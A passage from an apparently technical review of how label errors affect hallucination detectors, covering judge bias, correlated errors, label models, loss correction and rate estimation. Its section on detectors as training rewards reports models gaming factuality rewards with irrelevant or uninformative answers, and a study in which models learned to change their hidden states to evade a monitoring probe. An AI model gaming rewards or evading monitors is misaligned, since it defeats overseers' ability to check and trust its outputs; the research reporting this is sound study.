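If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 60 percent of the collected values and its maximum entropy is higher than 95 percent of them, its score is √(0.60 × 0.95) = 0.75. A high score means the model was unusually uncertain, either throughout the answer or at some point in it.

Villani and colleagues tested the method on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. A small judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, labelled the answers. They then flipped a growing share of the labels used to collect the entropies and left the test labels unchanged. The median AUC was 0.6531 with no flips and 0.6530 with half of the collection labels flipped. They conclude that the method can use imperfect judge labels "without any performance penalty".

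Flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, so a method that still performs equally well can't be benefiting from the labels. A probe trained on such labels would have nothing to learn, because a + b = 1. In this method, the labels decide only which answers supply the entropies for F₀, so flipping half of them amounts to collecting the entropies from a random half of all the answers, good and hallucinated. A version that uses all the answers and no labels also had a median AUC of 0.6531.

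F₀ matters so little because of how the scoring formula uses it. F₀ never decreases as entropy rises, so replacing it with a similar curve doesn't change how answers rank by mean entropy alone or by maximum entropy alone. The replacement can change only how the two combine, and it changes that little because the entropies of good and hallucinated answers overlap heavily. The largest gap between their two curves was only 0.10 in the median experiment.

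The experiment therefore supports using the method without labels, but it doesn't show how to learn from wrong labels. The median AUC of 0.65 is modest, though the method did about as well as several that need many sampled answers.

The judge's errors still affect the test score. Villani and colleagues put the usual accuracy of language-model judges at 80 to 90 percent. In the median experiment, GPT-4.1 nano labelled 27 percent of the answers hallucinated. If it mislabelled a random 10 percent of each class, a true AUC of about 0.73 would be measured as 0.65. If it mislabelled 15 percent, the same measured score would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.80. But if the judge tends to reject high-entropy answers, such as long or hesitant ones, its errors agree with the detector's, and the true AUC could be below 0.65.

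## When label errors follow a pattern

More training data can make up for random label errors, but not for errors that depend on something the detector can read from the hidden states, because the detector learns to reproduce those errors too.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 quiz answers are false and 600 are correct. Half of the correct answers add a true detail that the reference doesn't mention, as in "Paris, on the Seine". The labels are supposed to mark factual errors, but the labeller also flags these 300 answers. The table shows the results for a detector that copies the labels perfectly.

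| | Scored on the labels | Scored on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 700/700 = 100% | 400/700 = 57% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | none | 300 of 600 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 |

With 10,000 answers there would be 3,000 wrong labels, and they would all teach the same rule.

Under the formula for random errors, when the labeller misses no false answers, an answer with probability p of being false gets a label of 1 with probability q = p + a(1 − p), where a is the flip rate for good answers. If the labeller flipped a random half of the good answers, a would be 0.5 for every answer and q would still rise with p. Here a is 1 for detailed answers and 0 for plain ones, so a detailed answer with a 10 percent chance of being false gets q = 1, while a plain answer with a 90 percent chance gets q = 0.9. The detector ranks the detailed answer as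 the more likely hallucination even though it is less likely to be false, and no threshold can correct that ranking.

Detectors pick up such visible features. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, in which people marked unsupported content in answers, summaries and descriptions written from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86 percent of the descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52 percent of the answers and 46 percent of the summaries. A rule that flags every description and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71. Four published detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's network and the semantic entropy probe, scored between 0.70 and 0.75. A linear probe on one hidden state identified whether the task was a description with an AUC of 1.0.

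The link between task and hallucination in RAGTruth is real, not a labelling error. But a detector could learn a labeller's habit in the same way, and what it learns may be useless on other datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues took five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

### Detail, length and obscure names

Added detail is a common source of patterned errors. In the Helsinki study, removing it from correct answers cut GPT-5 mini's false positives by more than half. Answer length is another common source, because ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores whether or not they are correct.

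A third source is the amount of evidence available online. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if web search was inconclusive. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of VeriScore, a similar labeller that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with ten search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected.

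When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The label of a true claim therefore depends partly on how much people have written about its subject. Hidden states probably differ between famous and obscure names, in which case a detector can learn to flag the obscure ones.

Strong associations between names can make false answers harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted questions by how strongly the names in the question and the answer are associated. When the association was stronger, models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often over ten attempts, even when it was wrong. A labeller that relies on agreement between samples would label many of these wrong answers as correct. Every detector in the study also got worse as the association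 grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations.

### How to count a refusal

*The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals such as "I don't know" as hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors that must work on unfamiliar models, counted them as acceptable. Its judge, GPT-4o, compares each answer with a list of accepted answers and, where available, known wrong ones, and labels it "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". A program then merges "correct" and "abstention" into one class. Deng and colleagues argue that a judge with only two options is more likely to mistake stated uncertainty for a factual error.

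Salehmohamed and colleagues' labelling rule for SQuAD 2.0 counts a refusal as good only if the paragraph doesn't contain an answer. This suits a reading test, where declining to give an available answer is a mistake. Their judge separately recorded whether each answer was a refusal, so other researchers can apply a different convention to the same data.

The effect can be very large. Amatya and colleagues asked 1,000 SimpleQA questions of Llama 3.1 8B and versions of it trained with methods meant to improve accuracy. The table shows hallucination rates under each convention, calculated from their results for three of the models. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the SQuAD rule gives the same rates as counting every refusal as a hallucination.

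| Model | Refused | Refusals count as hallucinated | Refusals left out | Refusals count as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 96.6% | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| Trained with FactGRPO | 41.4% | 94.8% | 91.1% | 53.4% |
| Trained with FAITH | 0% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

The original model has the highest hallucination rate of the three under one convention and by far the lowest under another.

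Refusals also make a detector's score hard to interpret, because a detector that can only recognise the original model's refusals can score well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If refusals count as good, such a detector can flag everything else, which catches all 154 wrong answers and passes 812 of the 846 responses labelled good, for an AUC of 0.98. If refusals count as hallucinated, it can flag only the refusals, for an AUC of 0.92. The effect is usually smaller because few models decline four questions in five, but scoring a detector separately on attempted answers would reveal it.

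### Mistakes that judge and model share

If a judge has no reference answer and has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging, it will label the falsehood as correct.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often each pair of models chose the same option when both were wrong.

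| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for company, so choosing a strong judge from another company reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on legal questions, with the models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

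Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for the other models. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. Suppose the judge is also wrong on half of the questions that a model gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. The judge would then pass 30 percent of the model's hallucinations. In the experiment, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

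Judges normally read an answer and assess it, which may work better than comparing it with their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this more realistic setup with nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions. Every model answered each question twice, once with options to choose from and once in its own words. The judges marked the free answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference. The multiple-choice answers supplied each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge,

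similarity = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

This has the same form as kappa. c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because the judges were fairly capable and accurate models resemble one another. After controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, and 67 percent of those by Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, where it got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model got 41 percent.

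A reference answer should reduce this bias, since the judge no longer has to rely on its own knowledge for the main fact. Valjakka and colleagues gave their judges references, and two of the judges labelled their own answers along with those of other models. With the factual prompt, Gemma-2-9B missed 33 percent of its own hallucinations, 28 percent of Llama's and 40 percent of Mistral's. Llama-3-8B missed 63 percent of its own, 51 percent of Gemma's and 76 percent of Mistral's. Both missed the largest share in Mistral's answers, not their own. But two small judges can't settle the question, and Mistral's longer answers were harder for all the judges to label. References also cover little of a long answer, so a judge must still rely on its own knowledge for the added details.

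### Filters and refusals in use

A system could use a detector to block the answers it flags. In the example of 1,000 answers, users would see no false answers, but they would also lose all 300 correct answers with added detail. The remaining 300 would be correct but have no added detail. A filter that deletes single claims would likewise strip the added detail from each answer.

Amatya and colleagues measured a similar imbalance in a filter that removes irrelevant claims. Its language model was right about 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. Someone reading only the filtered text would notice almost nothing wrong. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop doubtful answers, wrong answers fell by more than 80 percent, but correct ones fell by half. Their test doesn't show how many correct answers were lost because of biased labels and how many because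 of ordinary detector errors.

A detector that has learned to flag obscure names could also make a system decline questions about little-documented people while answering the same questions about celebrities. Web-based labellers do reject many true claims, which is evidence for the first step in this process, but no one seems to have directly measured the final effect on refusals. That effect would be difficult to interpret because models probably know less about obscure people, so some extra refusals are appropriate. A fair test would compare refusal rates for well-known and obscure people on questions that the model answers correctly.

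### Detectors as training rewards

Training a model against a biased detector could do more damage than filtering with it, because the model can learn to produce answers that the detector scores well. In the worked example, a detailed correct answer would get as little reward as a false one, and only a plain correct answer would score well. Training on this reward could teach the model to leave out detail.

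Several experiments show that models exploit gaps in factuality rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared rewards with and without a term for relevance. Models trained with two rewards that lacked the term beat the original model in only 43.5 and 36.9 percent of comparisons. The second model had raised its scores by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. Combining the factuality reward with a relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 percent. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models avoided errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a related problem with automatic checks of faithfulness to supplied documents, which favour sentences copied from those documents.

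The reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues is weaker evidence than its summary suggests. It reports that 36 percent of the biographies from FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, contained true but irrelevant claims, and that the reward rises with the number of such claims. But FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range for methods that wrote long answers, which was 36 to 46 percent. The team also ran only a tenth of the published training steps. The model trained with FAITH wrote biographies with 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the original. FAITH's reward favours short answers because it accepts anything that the reference contains. But an earlier training stage on short reference answers also pushed the model towards short answers, and the team found that the later reward training changed the models little.

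Other experiments found less damage. The model that Prasad and colleagues trained with probe rewards made as many claims as before, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9 percent of 1,000 comparisons. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections from the trained model's hidden states as from the original's, so training hadn't made those states misleading. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the team acknowledges that a model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer. Outside hallucination research, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models first exploited a probe's existing mistakes and later changed their hidden states to evade it.

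None of these experiments varied the errors in the labels. Most of the measured failures came from rewards that left out something, such as relevance or completeness, and could have occurred even with accurate labels. A model could plausibly exploit labelling errors in the same way, by dropping correct details or avoiding obscure subjects, but these results don't demonstrate it. A direct test would train one model using a detector built from biased labels and another using a detector built from corrected labels, then count the true details in each model's answers.

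### When a biased detector is better than none

An imperfect detector may still be useful. Prasad and colleagues' monitoring probes miss many hallucinations, but running them on the original model and inserting its corrections as it wrote reduced hallucinations by roughly 30 percent without further training of the model. That figure comes from the same kind of grader that labelled the probes' training data, so the true reduction could be smaller.

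Whether blocking flagged answers is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Let the loss of a correct answer cost 1 and a false answer that reaches the user cost c. Each correct flag then saves c and each false alarm costs 1, so blocking helps on average if

c > (1 − precision)/precision.

In the worked example, the precision is 0.57 and c must exceed 0.75, so the biased detector is worth using even if a false answer is slightly less harmful than a missing one. This result depends on 40 percent of the answers being false. If only 5 percent were false and the detector still flagged half of the correct ones, it would produce 50 correct flags and 475 false alarms per 1,000 answers. Blocking would then help only if a false answer was more than 9.5 times as harmful as a missing one.

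A system can reduce the harm from false alarms by showing a warning or sending the answer to a person for checking. Even then, the calculation requires the detector's true precision, which has to be measured with careful labels because the biased labels would put it at 100 percent. If the detector is used as a reward, its precision has to be measured repeatedly, because training can change the answers until the original measurement no longer applies.

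An average can also hide which users the detector's errors affect most. Suppose that 100 of the 400 false answers in the example contain added detail. Every flag on a plain answer is right, but among detailed answers the detector flags 300 correct ones and 100 false ones, a precision of 25 percent. Someone whose questions call for detail benefits from the filter only if showing a false answer is more than three times as harmful as withholding a correct one.

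## Combining labellers and correcting for their errors

Adding a second labeller costs little once the answers exist, and comparing its labels with the first labeller's reveals some of the errors in both. The comparison misses errors they share, so combining labellers helps less when they often make the same mistakes.

### When two labellers agree

The simplest way to combine two labellers is to keep only the answers they label the same way. Suppose each is right on 80 percent of the answers and their errors are unrelated. Then both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the answers and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. They agree on 68 percent of the answers, and 64/68, or 94 percent, of those shared labels are right.

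If the two labellers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of answers that both get wrong rises to 0.04 + 0.16ρ, and the share that both get right rises to 0.64 + 0.16ρ. With ρ = 0.5, both are wrong on 12 percent of the answers and both are right on 72 percent. They agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, on 84 percent of the answers, but only 86 percent (72/84) of the labels they agree on are right. Even trained people share some errors. Chen and colleagues found that when two annotators agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. Individual annotators were right 77 percent of the time, so if their errors had been independent, the figure for agreed labels would have been about 92 percent or more.

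Labellers' errors can be correlated simply because some answers are hard for all of them. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are easy and 300 are hard, and each labeller is right on 92 percent of the easy ones and 52 percent of the hard ones, or 80 percent overall. Even if the labellers' errors are unrelated within each group, the correlation between any two labellers' errors across all the answers is 0.21.

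| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 700 | 300 |
| Labellers agree | 597 | 150 |
| Labellers agree on the wrong label | 4 | 69 |

Keeping only the answers on which the labellers agree discards half of the hard answers but only 15 percent of the easy ones, and almost all the remaining label errors are on hard answers. The training set then contains fewer of the borderline cases that the detector will have to classify in use, and the labels for those cases are close to random. If the test set is filtered the same way, it will be too easy and the detector's score will be too high.

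A cascade uses a second labeller only where the first can't decide. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, used one to label answers by factual correctness for training hallucination probes. Text matching settled the clear cases. An entailment model compared the rest with the reference, and GPT-4o mini labelled those it classed as neutral. The entailment model should class answers with true additions, such as "on the Seine", as neutral and so pass them to GPT-4o mini instead of rejecting them.

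GPT-4o mini could also reply "Uncertain", and the team checked those answers by hand and discarded some. People agreed with 96.1 percent of a random sample of 800 final labels, but this figure doesn't cover the discarded answers. There may have been many of these. MMLU has 14,041 questions, but only 10,555 labelled answers remained for Llama 3.1 8B and 9,112 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the team says its other filter, for invalid responses, removed only a small number.

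### Majority votes

A majority vote among three or more labellers gives every answer a label. If each labeller is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 90 percent of the time with three labellers and 98 percent with nine.

Real panels fall short of this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones,

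n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. However many judges join, the result can't exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, which fits the shared errors between models that Kim and colleagues found. In up to 28 percent of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

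No voting rule can correct an error that every judge makes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items that all nine of its judges got wrong. In the same study, weighting the judges according to their correlations gave the highest accuracy on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method using examples with trusted labels, because the best method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a small group does.

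### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives every labeller the same weight, even though some are much more accurate than others and they make different kinds of errors. On the Helsinki answers, for instance, the entailment model's errors were nearly all false positives, while ROUGE-L's were mostly false negatives. Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 that estimates separate flip rates for each labeller without needing any labels known to be correct.

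Let π be the share of answers that are hallucinated, and let a_j and b_j be labeller j's flip rates for good and hallucinated answers. The odds that a given answer is hallucinated are then

π/(1 − π) × r_1 × r_2 × …,

where r_j is (1 − b_j)/a_j if labeller j flags the answer and b_j/(1 − a_j) if it passes it. The procedure starts with majority votes as provisional labels and uses them to estimate π and the flip rates. It puts those estimates into the formula to get a new probability for every answer, re-estimates the flip rates from the new probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

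Suppose it has settled on π = 0.3 and these invented rates: a = 0.40 and b = 0.10 for ROUGE-L, a = 0.50 and b = 0.05 for an entailment model, and a = 0.10 and b = 0.20 for a judge. ROUGE-L and the entailment model flag an answer and the judge passes it. The odds are

0.43 × (0.90/0.40) × (0.95/0.50) × (0.20/0.90) = 0.41,

which is a probability of 0.29. A majority vote would label this answer hallucinated, but the model labels it good because the two labellers that flagged it often flag good answers.

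The multiplication is valid only if the labellers' errors are independent once the true class is known. The estimates of the flip rates depend on the same assumption, because they come from how often the labellers agree. This is easiest to see when each labeller is equally accurate on both classes. If labellers 1 and 2 have accuracies c_1 and c_2 and agree on a share A_12 of the answers, independence implies

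2A_12 − 1 = (2c_1 − 1)(2c_2 − 1).

Three labellers give three such equations, enough to solve for three accuracies. Suppose a judge is 90 percent accurate, ROUGE-L 80 percent and an entailment model 70 percent. If their errors were independent, ROUGE-L and the entailment model would agree on 62 percent of answers. But both tend to reject answers with added detail, so suppose they agree on 75 percent.

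| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if ROUGE-L and entailment share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Entailment model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The extra agreement looks like accuracy, so the best labeller now gets the lowest accuracy estimate. Even with more answers, the estimates would settle on the same wrong values.

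The resulting probabilities can also show which labels are doubtful. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses their entropy to rank judges' verdicts by risk. This measure can distinguish two answers with the same vote split if different judges dissented, which a simple vote count can't do. If every judge makes the same error, the verdict is still rated low risk.

Chen and colleagues have used the Dawid-Skene model on hallucination labels, but only to decide which human annotators to drop. The model may not work for combining ROUGE-L, entailment models and judges, because these labellers share errors for the reasons above.

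### Data programming

Data programming extends the idea to rules that cover only some of the answers. Each rule, called a labelling function, returns 1, returns 0 or abstains. One function might return 0 if the answer contains the reference, and another might return 1 if the answer gives a year that conflicts with it. A label model estimates each function's accuracy, mostly from how often the functions agree, and converts their votes into probabilities for training a detector. Snorkel is a well-known example. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) explains that some label models assume the functions are independent given the true label, while others include specific dependences between them.

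*SALUS* (2026) applies the method to a related problem, finding wrong reference answers in benchmarks for database queries. It uses functions based on different categories of evidence, and reports an average correlation of only 0.081 between functions from different categories. On 298 tasks that people had checked, removing one category lowered F1 by up to 0.044. A low correlation between votes doesn't prove that the errors are independent. If two functions were each 80 percent accurate, with independent errors and classes of equal size, their votes would have a correlation of 0.36, so a value near zero may mean that many of the functions are weak.

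Correct labels can also be used to improve the labelling rules themselves. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) uses a small set of correct labels to repair the rules before passing their votes to Snorkel. For hallucination labels, such a set might reveal that a rule rejects true additions, an error that can't be found by checking only whether the rules agree.

### Changing the training loss

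A detector can train directly on the probabilities from a label model, which are called soft labels. With a soft label of y = 0.29, the usual loss is lowest when the detector predicts p = 0.29, so a doubtful answer has a weak influence on the detector instead of a strong and possibly wrong one. Training on soft labels also keeps the borderline cases that agreement filtering discards. Park and colleagues used soft labels for hallucination detection, but derived them from clusters of hidden states rather than a label model. Salehmohamed and colleagues could have made soft labels from their two labellers but trained on the judge's labels alone.

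Loss correction keeps the original labels and uses known flip rates. The formula for random errors turns a true probability p into the probability of a label of 1, q = a + (1 − a − b)p. The detector still outputs p, but training compares q with the label:

L = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)].

GPT-5 mini with the short faithfulness prompt has a = 0.53 and b = 0.03. With these values, ordinary training would give an answer that is certainly good a score of 0.53. With the correction, the loss for such an answer is lowest at p = 0, so the scores can again be read as probabilities and the usual threshold of 0.5 applies. The correction should improve the AUC only slightly, because random errors hardly affect the ranking when there are enough examples.

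Loss correction assumes that the labeller's errors are random. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the labeller flagged all the correct answers with added detail and none of the plain ones, for an average a of 0.5. Correcting with a = 0.5 and b = 0 gives q = 0.5 + 0.5p. The detailed answers always have a label of 1, so q is 1 for them, which makes p 1 as well, and the detector still flags the same 300 correct answers. Using separate flip rates for detailed and plain answers wouldn't help either, because a is 1 for the detailed ones and their labels don't distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones.

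### Finding and fixing wrong labels

Another approach is to find individual labels that are probably wrong and remove or replace them. Confident learning does this using a classifier's predictions. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so the classifier can't have memorised the examples it is predicting. For each class, it then sets a threshold equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples with that label.

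For instance, suppose the classifier gives the answers labelled good an average probability of 0.80 of being good. An answer labelled hallucinated is then a suspect if its probability of being good is 0.85, but not if it is 0.70, even though the classifier still rates it as more likely good than hallucinated. The method uses the number of suspects to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and removes that many, starting with the least plausible.

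*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared confident learning with many simpler methods in 17 settings. Each method could select as many examples as there were wrong labels, and was scored by the share of wrong labels it missed. The most consistent method averaged the predicted probabilities over all of training, then measured how far the most probable other class was ahead of the assigned one. The table compares this method with a version of confident learning that uses separate classifiers, as described above.

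| Dataset | Kind of error | Wrong labels | Missed, averaged predictions | Missed, confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random, any other class | 20% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | random, one particular class | 20% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10N | real | 9% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| Clothing1M | real | 38% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Food-101N | real | 19% | 35.1% | 44.7% |

Such methods can save a lot of checking. If 900 of 10,000 labels were wrong, a reviewer who checked the 900 highest-scoring examples would find about 690 errors in the CIFAR-10N setting, compared with about 80 in a random selection of the same size. But in this table, both methods missed a far larger share of the real errors than of the random ones. In one Clothing1M category, 1,185 labels were wrong and only 149 were right, and most methods did no better than chance. A classifier trained mainly on wrong labels learns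 the wrong rule and does not flag examples that follow it. The same would happen with the 300 detailed answers.

The benchmark covers images and tables but no text. Its winning method also loses part of its advantage when there are two classes, because the gap between the classes ranks examples in the same order as the probability of the assigned label. The two measures gave identical results on the two datasets with two classes. Averaging predictions over training could still help with hallucination labels, since it outperformed a single late prediction in most settings.

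Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, work with text, but with labels for topic and sentiment rather than hallucination. They train two adapters on the same language model, restricting one to learn mostly the right labels and the other mostly the wrong ones. They count a label as right if it fits the first adapter better than the second, and GPT-4o relabels the other examples. On a set of questions sorted by type, with 20 percent random errors in the labels, the method identified right labels with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.81 and 0.89 for the usual method of selecting examples with a low loss.

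The method also relies on GPT-4o to find reliable examples, by keeping labels that match GPT-4o's own. If a similar judge had produced the original labels, the two would share errors and this step would keep them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with BERT, errors from labelling rules were much harder to identify from the loss than random errors, which suggests that any method based on the loss has the same limit.

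### Correcting a measured hallucination rate

A labeller's errors also distort the reported share of hallucinated answers. If the flip rates are known, rearranging the formula for q gives the true rate,

θ = (q − a)/(1 − a − b),

where q is now the share of all answers that the labeller flags. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. With a = 0.158 and b = 0.194, the rates from Obeso and colleagues' test of web-checked labels, a flagged share of 30 percent becomes 0.142/0.648, or about 22 percent. With these rates, the uncorrected share is too high whenever the true rate is below a/(a + b) = 45 percent, and too low above that.

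Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval. It has to allow for the fact that a and b are themselves estimates from answers that people have checked. If the sample contains m_0 good and m_1 hallucinated answers and the labeller has run on n answers, the variance of θ is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m_0 + θ² b(1 − b)/m_1] / (1 − a − b)².

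Running the labeller on more answers reduces only the first term. The other two depend on the human checks. A poor labeller makes the denominator smaller, which increases all three terms.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the human labels. Let h be the share of a random sample that people label hallucinated, and f the share of the same sample that the labeller flags. The estimate is

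θ = h + w(q − f),

where w is 1 in the simplest version. If people find 21 percent hallucinated and the labeller flags 29 percent of the sample but 30 percent of all answers, the estimate is 22 percent. The labeller's result on the full set corrects for a sample that happened to contain slightly too few hallucinations. Choosing w according to how closely the two sets of labels agree makes the estimate more precise.

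The next table shows the approximate 95 percent margin, in percentage points, that these formulas give for the same example. The true rate is 22 percent, and the labeller has run on a very large number of answers.

| Random human checks | Human labels alone | Flip-rate correction | Prediction-powered, w = 1 | Prediction-powered, best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.5 | ±15.9 | ±11.1 | ±9.3 |
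| 200 | ±5.7 | ±7.9 | ±5.5 | ±4.6 |
| 1,000 | ±2.6 | ±3.6 | ±2.5 | ±2.1 |

With 50 checks, the flip-rate correction gives an interval from 6 to 38 percent, which is less precise than using the human labels alone. The best prediction-powered version is about as precise as human labels alone would be with 50 percent more checks. This gain is modest because the labeller makes many errors, and a more accurate labeller would help more.

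Lee, Zeng and colleagues argue that the flip-rate correction remains valid when the checked answers come from a dataset with a different hallucination rate, whereas the alternatives they examined can become biased. A team could then measure a and b once and reuse them, but only if the flip rates stay the same. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 53 percent of a set of correct answers at full length but only 23 percent of the shortened versions. Suppose a team measures a = 0.23 on short answers and uses it to correct results for long ones, and b is 0.03 for both. If 20 percent of the long answers are hallucinated, the judge flags 62 percent of them, and the corrected estimate is about 52 percent.

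Detector scores have the same problem. Reversing the earlier formula for random errors in test labels gives a true AUC of 0.5 + (measured AUC − 0.5)/(1 − u − v), where u and v are the shares of wrong labels among those marked hallucinated and good. But if 20 percent of the entities were hallucinated and the only errors were false positives at the measured rate, Obeso and colleagues' AUC of 0.90 on LongFact would become an impossible 1.15. Scoring the detector on human labels avoids these assumptions, but small samples give imprecise results. For an AUC of 0.85, the margin of error is roughly ±0.15 with 50 random checks, ±0.07 with 200 and ±0.03 with 1,000.

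### Which answers people should check

The most productive answers to review are those on which labellers disagree, because at least one label must be wrong. In the example with two labellers and an error correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 160 of 1,000 answers. Reviewing those 160 fixes every error that only one labeller made but leaves 120 answers that both got wrong. A random sample of 100 answers on which they agree would contain about 14 of these shared errors, enough to show that agreement is not reliable.

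*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* reviewed only the cases where the original label and the two language models did not all agree. It accepted the other labels without checking them, so any error shared by all three stayed in the revised labels and counted in the models' favour.

The evaluation sample has to be random, and it should not be used to train the detector or choose its threshold. Reviewed disagreements can go into the training set, but they are harder than average, so testing on them alone would be misleading. They can contribute to an overall rate only if the calculation weights disagreements and agreements by their true shares of the data.

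How people check a judge's labels also matters. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code that uses nonexistent packages or functions, people labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output. The judge found 93 percent of the hallucinations, with a precision of 0.89. These figures imply that it found about 42 of 45 hallucinated responses, so the 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 82 to 98 percent. Before computing the results, the reviewers re-examined only the responses on which they and the judge disagreed. This could correct human mistakes that had lowered the judge's score, but not those that had raised it.

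### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Human labels not needed for evaluation can also be used to train the detector, but a fixed budget can pay for either a few of these or many weak labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on ordinary yes-or-no language tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, produced by a model with half a billion parameters, at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix of the two at each budget.

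| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, a correct label is worth its higher price. These prices exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeller. Larger models needed fewer examples. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels were enough to bring out most of Llama 3 70B's existing ability on a multiple-choice test, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter model.

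Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels on the examples where the model's predictions were least certain after the weak stage. Accuracy rose from 77 to 79 percent with a budget of $257, a gain about the size of the error margins, and didn't change with $1,025. For hallucination labels, this selection could miss the most harmful errors, because a detector that has learned to flag added detail is certain about answers that contain it.

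These experiments fine-tuned a whole language model, so the budgets don't carry over directly to probes, which may need fewer labels. The following year, Park and colleagues tested a similar mixture on hallucination labels, and a few dozen labelled answers accounted for most of the performance. But even those labels came from similarity to a reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few dozen careful human labels would add to a large set of weak ones.
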